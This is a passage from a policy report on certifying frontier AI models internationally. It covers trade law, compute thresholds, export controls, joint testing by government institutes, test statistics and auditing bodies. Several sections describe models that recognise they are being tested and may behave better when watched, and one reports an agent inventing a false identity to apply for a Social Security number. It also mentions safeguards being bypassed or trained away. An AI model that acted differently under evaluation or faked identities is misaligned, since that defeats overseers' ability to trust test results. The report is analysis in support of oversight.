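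A ban would be hardest to enforce on products made with the help of AI. If a Vietnamese company designs a chair with an uncertified model and ships it to Canada, a customs officer cannot tell from the chair that the model was used. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for marking digital files, as well as the timber trade, in which certified companies document wood from the forest to the shop. A similar paper trail for AI would rely on companies to declare every model they had used. A workable ban would probably have to cover only products that contain or run on a model.

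Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) could now try taxing AI services from uncertified countries instead of banning them. From 1998, members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, including software downloads, according to Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026). *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026) reports that the agreement ended after ministers failed to renew it in March 2026. Members would still need a way to count the transactions and a legal reason for charging some members more than others.

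### Would trade law allow the bans?

Trager and colleagues thought the bans would be compatible with WTO law if they were well designed. In an appendix, they relied on three parts of that law. The main agreements on goods and services let governments restrict trade to protect life or health, if the restrictions do not discriminate arbitrarily. Both agreements also have exceptions for essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade allows safety rules for products and favours rules based on international standards, and the new organisation could supply those standards.

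A ban might also have to pass a "necessity test". WTO judges would weigh the importance of the ban's aim, how much the ban contributed to it and how far it restricted trade, and ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. The authors were confident about the importance of the aim. How much the ban contributed and whether there were alternatives would depend on the details, and a ban that anyone could evade by downloading a file might not contribute much.

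Later legal writing is less reassuring. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* says it is unresolved whether generative AI is a good or a service, but argues for treating it mainly as a service. The agreement on technical barriers covers only goods, so treating generative AI this way would remove one of the appendix's three supports. 고 (2026), in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*, an article by a South Korean trade official, adds that the agreement assumes tangible, unchanging products, while AI keeps changing. Sekine (2024), in *EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers WTO rules unsuited to governing AI at all. Even the EU's bans on certain uses of AI, which don't single out any country, could conflict with the agreements on services and technical barriers, according to *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024).

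Lawyers also disagree about the security exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence and International Economic Law* argues that they could cover sanctions against countries whose AI policies threaten national security. Bot Populi's *What does trade have to do with AI regulation* calls the exception for goods extremely limited. The exception opens with broad wording but applies only in listed circumstances, such as trade in nuclear materials or arms, and war or another international emergency. A general worry about a foreign regulator's competence does not easily fit any of these.

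The most awkward precedent for this proposal is a WTO dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the way it applied the ban, partly because the ban excluded even shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from uncertified countries. The United States later won after making its rules more flexible. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would have the same fault if it excluded a careful developer because of its government's failings. Letting such developers qualify on their own would make the ban easier to defend, but it would also reduce the pressure on their governments to join.

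### Does training compute still identify dangerous models?

The licensing rules need a way to identify frontier models before anyone has tested them. Trager and colleagues used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models and because regulators can estimate compute in advance.

There is little agreement on how high to set the computing threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at about 2 × 10²¹ and GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest threshold would have required a licence for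 GPT-2, which few people would now call dangerous. The 2023 proposal's figure is a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed, so today it would probably cover many unremarkable models.

A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can arrange their training to stay under the line, and better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing. Further training after the main run can change a model's behavior with little computing, so someone could download a licensed model and train away its safeguards without coming near any threshold.

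Compute still seems useful as a first filter, if regulators also test what models can do and reassess them after significant changes. Scholefield and colleagues cite advice to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Few parliaments could legislate that often, so the international standard would have to let regulators change the threshold without a new law. An auditor who visited every few years would then be judging whether a regulator had kept its threshold up to date.

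### The powers governments already have

Three governments have acquired or tried out powers over frontier models that resemble parts of the 2023 proposal, but none of these powers depends on an international certificate.

The EU comes closest to having a market-access condition. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to a provider wherever it is based, so the EU needs staff who can evaluate the models but does not have to judge the American or Chinese regulator.

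On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

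The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

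This was fast, and it worked on a model kept on the developer's own servers. But the order's legal basis is doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The order cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to the whole world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the underlying technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

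In October 2026, China published draft controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The draft would therefore not restrict the kind of access that the United States cut off in June.

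The American and Chinese measures restrict exports, while the 2023 proposal relies mainly on import restrictions by its members. An export control lets a government withhold its own companies' models from other countries, but it gives those countries no say. It is also unclear whether the United States would let outsiders check its work. The administration has not published its framework for testing frontier models before release, and international auditors would find it hard to certify a regulator without reading its rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

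### A chip agreement and a treaty with a pause

Later researchers kept parts of the 2023 proposal but chose different means of enforcement. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries whose rules the agency had not certified could not import the most advanced chips. Governments would introduce the agreement in stages, first giving each chip an identity number and recording its owner, then carrying out random audits and perhaps adding controls to the chips themselves.

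This avoids the problem of the Vietnamese chair, because a chip is a physical object that customs officers can find. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment covered by nuclear export controls. But a country that already has enough chips, or can make its own, has less to fear from losing access to them. The agreement would also depend heavily on the United States and its allies, which control much of the supply. Belfield also proposes that they build frontier AI together, so other countries could reasonably suspect that the certificate was meant to keep them behind. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

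Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that again focuses on developers. Any model above a compute threshold would need audits of the model and of the company's information security and governance. An international network of government AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Other treaty proposals they reviewed would allow the largest models only in a joint international laboratory, or not at all.

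Unlike an import ban, a pause would stop a dangerous model during training, before anyone could download it. It would also apply to models that a company uses only internally. But the auditors would need the close access to frontier companies that the 2023 proposal left to national regulators. The United States and China would also have to let an international network halt their companies' work.

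## Whether AI evaluation results can support a certificate

A government needs test results it can trust, whether it wants to pause a training run, ban an import or approve a model for its banks. Suppose Brazil's central bank receives a British report that a model is unlikely to help with fraud. To rely on the report, the bank needs to know that the test measured what it cares about, which researchers call validity. A second laboratory using the same method should get much the same result. The testers must have had enough time and access to find problems that the developer missed or hid. The result must also apply when Brazilian banks use the model in Portuguese and with their own software.

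### Ten institutes that test together

The best evidence on whether AI tests meet these conditions comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also gives a political aim for American participation, to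 "counter authoritarian influence".

The network does not certify anything. Its members have published three joint exercises. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one. Singapore and South Korea published a further test of their own in June 2026.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading and general knowledge | 14, in the knowledge test |
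| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Requests involving crime, privacy and copyright, and attempts to get round safeguards | 10 |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 hacking challenges | 9, in the fraud and data-leak tasks |
| June 2026 (Singapore and South Korea) | Three unnamed models | 12 office, customer service and personal tasks | Not a language test |

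### Same model, different scores

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama, a model anyone can download, on the same school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported initial scores of 96.4 per cent from the American team, 94.8 from the British and 89.9 from the Singaporean. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software read the answers and how much it let the model write. After correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

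On a reading test, the same model scored 82.7 with the American team, 77.5 with Singapore's and 73.3 with Britain's. The American team had let the model reason step by step and had spent time improving the model's instructions. Debugging could not remove the gap, because none of the teams had made a mistake. If a certificate had required a score of 80, the model would have passed only in the American team's test.

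Extra effort by the testers makes a model look better when they are testing a useful skill such as reading, but worse when they are testing a dangerous one such as hacking. A developer seeking a certificate of low hacking ability would therefore benefit most from a hurried or unskilled assessor.

The 2026 test was a stricter check of repeatability. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested three AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the last one, without revealing that its own side was thinking of suing. Singapore and South Korea used the same tasks, scoring criteria and AI judge, but each built its own testing software. Each agent attempted each task ten times. The table gives the share of completed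 runs in which the agent did everything correctly and safely:

| Tasks written by | Agent | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues concluded that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. That seems slightly too pessimistic, since five of the six pairs of results are within five percentage points of each other. The institutes also agreed about safety in the sixth pair, where Agent B handled the data safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of South Korea's 60. But the agent completed the tasks correctly much more often in Singapore, so with a pass mark of 50 per cent, its certification would have depended on which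 institute ran the test.

Results can also vary within one laboratory. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models tried each challenge ten times in the hacking part of the July 2025 exercise. On the easier set of 79 challenges, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49 per cent of the challenges, and the other model did so on 57 per cent. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove. The main fraud and data-leak results, however, came from a single run.

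### What a score measures

In the fraud and data-leak tests, one model passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because on some harmless tasks the testers also failed an agent that could not operate the software. In English, such breakdowns affected roughly 30 per cent of harmless tasks. A foreign official who saw only the pass rate could mistake an agent's inability to use the software for unsafe behaviour.

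An incompetent agent can also look safe, because it cannot leak anything in an email it never manages to send. Baek and colleagues therefore scored correctness and safety separately, and left out safety questions about steps the agent never reached. These made up 19 per cent of the safety questions for one agent in South Korea's tests.

Laboratories increasingly use AI models to mark test answers, because reading them all would take people too long. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers in the February 2025 exercise. The two disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 8.3 per cent in French. The judge often accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In the later tests of agents, disagreement ranged from 15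 to 41 per cent, depending on the judge and the language. Human reviewers did not always agree with one another, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name.

Some test questions are valid in one country but not in another. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright in Canada, because the copyright had expired there. Results also varied by language. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, but both models protected privacy less well in English than in their best other language.

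An AI system's abilities also vary by language. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated a test of AI agents into ten languages and ran it on seven agents. All seven did worse in the translated tests than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points, and larger models did not close the gap. Brazil's central bank should therefore want tests in Portuguese.

### What the institutes have agreed

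In February 2026 the network published its points of agreement in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to learn and publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work. They should check transcripts for errors, report each test separately, state the uncertainty in their results and consider other languages and cultures. Their main findings should make sense to non-specialists.

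The list of open questions is more revealing. Members had not settled:

- whether every test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
- how much they should disclose about dangerous abilities
- how far reports should follow a fixed template
- how to test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone

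An international certificate would need at least a working answer to each of these questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that some members have since proposed answers. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold material that could help attackers. France's institute would start with the decision a test is meant to inform and ask what result would change that decision.

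The network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The document advises evaluators to keep full records, including the exact model version, the settings and the company whose computers ran the model. The company matters because the same model can have noticeably different abilities when different companies run it. It also advises evaluators to check AI judges against human judgement. If evaluators adjust their instructions to get the best out of a model, the document advises them to set aside some questions, typically 20 to 30 per cent, and use only those for the final score.

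This advice is sound and would have shortened the investigation in the pilot. But the guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions, mainly to measure what a model can do. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, measurements of how often a model misbehaves, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. A safety certificate would rely on most of these. The members plan to work on tests of agents next.

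### How much a clean test proves

Even a valid and repeatable test has a limit that depends on its size. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of:

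(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. If the model handled ten million similar requests a day, that would mean 100,000 failures daily. Stronger claims need many more runs:

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at five minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
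| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | 28 years |

Five minutes is a rough assumption. Average run times in the Singapore and South Korea test ranged from 28 seconds to about 13 minutes, depending on the task and the model.

Writing three million different, realistic tasks and marking the results would be a bigger obstacle to a one-in-a-million claim than computing time, because a laboratory that ran 1,000 copies of the model at once could finish the runs in about ten days. If a person spent five minutes on each transcript, the marking would take about 150 years of full-time work. An AI judge would be faster, but if it raised a false alarm in just 1 per cent of runs, people would still have to check 30,000 transcripts. If the judge missed a fifth of real failures, the laboratory would need 3.75 million runs instead of 3 million. A single confirmed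 failure would raise the requirement from 3 million to about 4.7 million runs, with no further failures allowed.

The runs must also be independent, so repeating a task is a poor substitute for writing a new one. Agent B's 60 safe runs in Singapore covered only six tasks, each repeated ten times. Sixty independent safe runs would rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent. But if an agent always behaves the same way on a given task, these runs amount to six independent results, which rule out only rates above 39 per cent. The agent's clean record did not carry over to the six tasks that South Korea wrote, where it broke at least one safety rule in 22 of the 55 runs it completed in Singapore's system, or 40 per cent.

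Deliberate misuse also invalidates the calculation, because attackers look for a model's weak points instead of asking typical questions. If a model failed on average once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who guessed at random would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, and a skilled attacker would need fewer attempts to have the same chance.

### When the model recognises the test

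The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would in use. In the July 2025 exercise, led by Singapore and the UK AI Security Institute, some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English alone for one model and five for the other. In one, the agent invented a false identity and submitted an application for a US Social Security number, while describing the task as a simulation to use responsibly.

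In that case the model may have behaved worse because it thought nothing was at stake, so the test could have overstated the danger. A certifier would worry more about a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the test runs and always behaves safely in those. If it fails at a rate q when it does not recognise the test, then:

failure rate in the test = (1 − r) × q

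After 300 clean runs, a model's failure rate in the test is probably below 1 per cent. If the model recognised 90 per cent of the runs as tests, its failure rate in ordinary use could still be 10 per cent. If it recognised 99 per cent of them, the clean record would rule out only very high failure rates. If it recognised every run, even three million clean runs would provide no evidence about ordinary use.

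Testers do not know r. They can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the network's guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this as an open research problem. The guidance says evaluators should report any such remarks and discuss how they affect the result, but it gives no method for correcting the score.

More realistic tests should help, but models may still recognize them. Baek and colleagues used widely available software tools and disguised the file names and web addresses that might have given the test away, yet their reviewers still found agents behaving as if they knew they were in a simulation. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching, according to NPR. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less pessimistic about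 current models, telling NPR there was fairly strong evidence that they do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. This reduces the worry about deliberate deception, but a model does not need a long-term plan to behave differently in a test.

### Four levels of assurance

Testers also need to know whether the developer is hiding anything. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Its proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify, as Brundage and colleagues explain:

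| Level | Evidence | What auditors could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of standard tests, plus company documents taken largely on trust | Abilities that are hard to bring out; deliberate concealment | Already, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, including confidential information and a check that customers get the tested model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | A near-term goal |
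| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models, records and staff, and an account of all major computing use | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware itself, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

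The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes the top level as "treaty-grade". Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with shared safety standards. Distrustful governments have the most to gain from an international certificate, but a government that expected the developer to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on an AAL-3 result when the stakes were very high.

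Audit costs are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

To estimate the worst a model could do, auditors need to test a version without safeguards as well as the one customers use, because an attacker might find a way around the safeguards. They also need a secure place to work where the developer cannot watch the tests and prepare for the next ones. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried technology that protects both the model and the test questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

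Current practice does not always meet even the lowest level. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release and got four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that independent work often needs at least 20. Access was much less of a problem in the network's joint exercises, because anyone could download most of the models. The exercises are therefore weak evidence that the institutes could work together on an unreleased model.

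Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to its own employees'. That access could provide much of the information AAL-2 requires, if the evaluators are free to use it and report what they find. The higher levels mainly address deception by the company and would not by themselves show how a model behaves when it detects no sign of testing, though full access to the model's internal workings would help researchers study this.

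### Is it too early to certify?

Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively and that results become less accurate as systems become more complex. On this view, a certificate would give official status to numbers that depend on the laboratory's software, the judge and the choice of tasks.

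The reply is that a certificate does not have to claim that a model is safe. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. For Brazil's central bank, an invented example might read:

> In May, the laboratory tested version 4.2 of the model, with its safeguards on, using 3,000 different requests in Portuguese for help with bank fraud. The model helped with none of them. If real requests resemble these, it would probably help with fewer than one in 1,000. The laboratory could not tell whether the model detected that it was being tested. This certificate expires after 90 days, or earlier if the developer changes the model.

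Existing methods could support a statement like this if people checked enough of the marking. The bank could use it to compare models and decide what other protections it needed. The laboratory would also have to publish how it chose the requests, since agent B's record shows how much the results depend on that choice.

The reply is much weaker for rare disasters, which are a large part of why governments want to oversee frontier models. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be too high. A certificate for this kind of risk could only describe how hard a skilled team had tried to get dangerous help from the model, and it would give little assurance if the team had tried for only four days.

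A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, so testing laboratories need much less evidence to justify refusing a certificate than granting one. An international body could start by quickly sharing findings of dangerous abilities and issuing certificates only for narrow claims.

Short expiry dates would keep those claims accurate but require more audits. Repeating an AAL-1 audit every month would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year for each model, at Brundage and colleagues' prices. A frontier developer could afford that. Finding auditors would be harder, because only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI models, according to an estimate quoted by NPR.

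## Who would assess the developers, and who would pay

An international body would probably have to accredit assessors instead of employing enough of its own. It could accredit government institutes, private verifiers with a state licence, or a standards body that the AI industry pays for. Any of them could hire skilled testers, but it is harder to determine what an assessor would lose by reporting bad news about a developer.

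### Government institutes

National AI institutes have the fewest commercial ties, because developers do not pay for their tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

A proposed American framework would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the US Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline, so a staff shortage at CAISI would not delay releases. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

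Skilled testers and computing time are expensive. Britain started the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023, a sum many countries could not justify spending to examine a handful of foreign companies. A government institute also answers to politicians. American officials might hesitate to publish a finding that helped a Chinese competitor, and other governments would have trouble telling whether those officials had withheld anything.

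### A market for private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed dividing the work between government and private firms. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public.

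Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a voluntary version with "independent verification organizations". A developer that opted in and was certified by one of them would get some protection from lawsuits. Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who opposes the idea, points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could impose real penalties on a developer. Fathom's verifiers could only refuse to certify it, and would lose income by doing so.

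### What California enacted

Fathom's idea became the basis for a California law, SB 813. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill, which at that stage would have created a state commission on AI safety. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the full text of the first law, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has the official summary of the second:

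| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for auditors with proven expertise in AI risk | A public register of AI auditors |
| Main deadline | The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | The register must open by 1 January 2029, when unregistered auditors must stop selling the audits it covers |
| Money | Verifiers may charge developers market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result | Auditors pay the state an annual fee |
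| Independence | Verifiers may not depend on the developer's management or operations | Auditors may not have interests that would impair their objectivity, or seek a job with the company during the audit |
| Penalty for the auditor | Suspension or loss of the designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

SB 813 is much weaker than either proposal behind it. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and those that do get no immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit as evidence, but not as conclusive evidence. Verifiers must report each year on their methods and funding, but the law does not require them to publish their findings about individual developers.

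SB 813 also allows a developer to dismiss a strict verifier and hire a more lenient one without telling anybody. European medical device manufacturers, by contrast, have to disclose an earlier refusal. AB 1405 also became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit.

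The California laws could still be useful to an international body. SB 813 directs the agency to consider international standards and, where practicable, to accept auditors' reports prepared under similar rules elsewhere, so California could probably recognise internationally accredited assessors without passing another law. California may also go further by itself. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the governor asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host evaluators permanently.

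### Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis wants the money to come mostly from the industry, but through a single organisation. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers. Its members pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

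The AI body would set benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as "frontier-class". At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests related to national security. Models from start-ups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the thresholds.

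Developers would help design the first tests. This is practical because they know the models best, but it would also let them prepare for the tests. Hassabis therefore wants the body to develop hidden tests later and replace outdated ones, perhaps every quarter. Once the procedure had proved effective, models would have to pass it before developers could deploy them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the risks became serious enough.

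Hassabis says the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. TechCentral reported that independent experts would hold the majority, alongside representatives of industry and government. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day.

The comparison with FINRA is weakened by the difference in membership. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can survive angering any one of them. If five AI developers funded a certification body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, and any of them could threaten to leave as long as membership was voluntary. An independent majority on the board would help, but the board would still need the developers' money to pay staff.

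The legal basis is also awkward. Fortune (2026) notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. Bloomberg had reported that the SEC would oversee the AI body. The SEC's staff know securities markets, not AI, and might struggle to tell whether the body had set its thresholds too high.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. TechCentral quotes him as saying that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". He has noted that comparable international bodies, such as the Financial Action Task Force, worked because ignoring their rules had consequences.

 

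### The reported Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the developers have since begun planning a body of their own. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave details, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. It reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Later articles mostly repeat this report, so they do not confirm it independently.

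The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of The Information's findings. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out what the companies' voluntary promises require, and set qualifications for independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. Some thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up.

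The White House had earlier considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly. The White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. SAFA would therefore lack the federal supervision that Hassabis had included in his design, following FINRA. Zuckerberg still prefers to leave each company responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

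An international body could use SAFA's test methods or its rules for incident reports, which the developers understand better than anyone. It should be much more careful about using SAFA's auditor qualifications, because the three companies would help decide who was fit to audit them. The list of possible scientific advisers reportedly included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that assesses the same companies. Not everyone on the list had heard from the planners, and there is no sign that she accepted a role. But so few people have the necessary skills that such conflicts will be hard to avoid.

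### Auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

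The outside auditor must assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This task is narrow: if a company intends its monitoring software to flag only the most blatant hacking attempts, and it does, the auditor can report that the control works. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

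CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the White House and the companies set at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to hold the first board committee review. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

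The Accord could quickly create demand for auditors at six large companies. But the companies choose the auditors, and the reports go to the companies' own boards. A foreign government would see a report only if someone agreed to release it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

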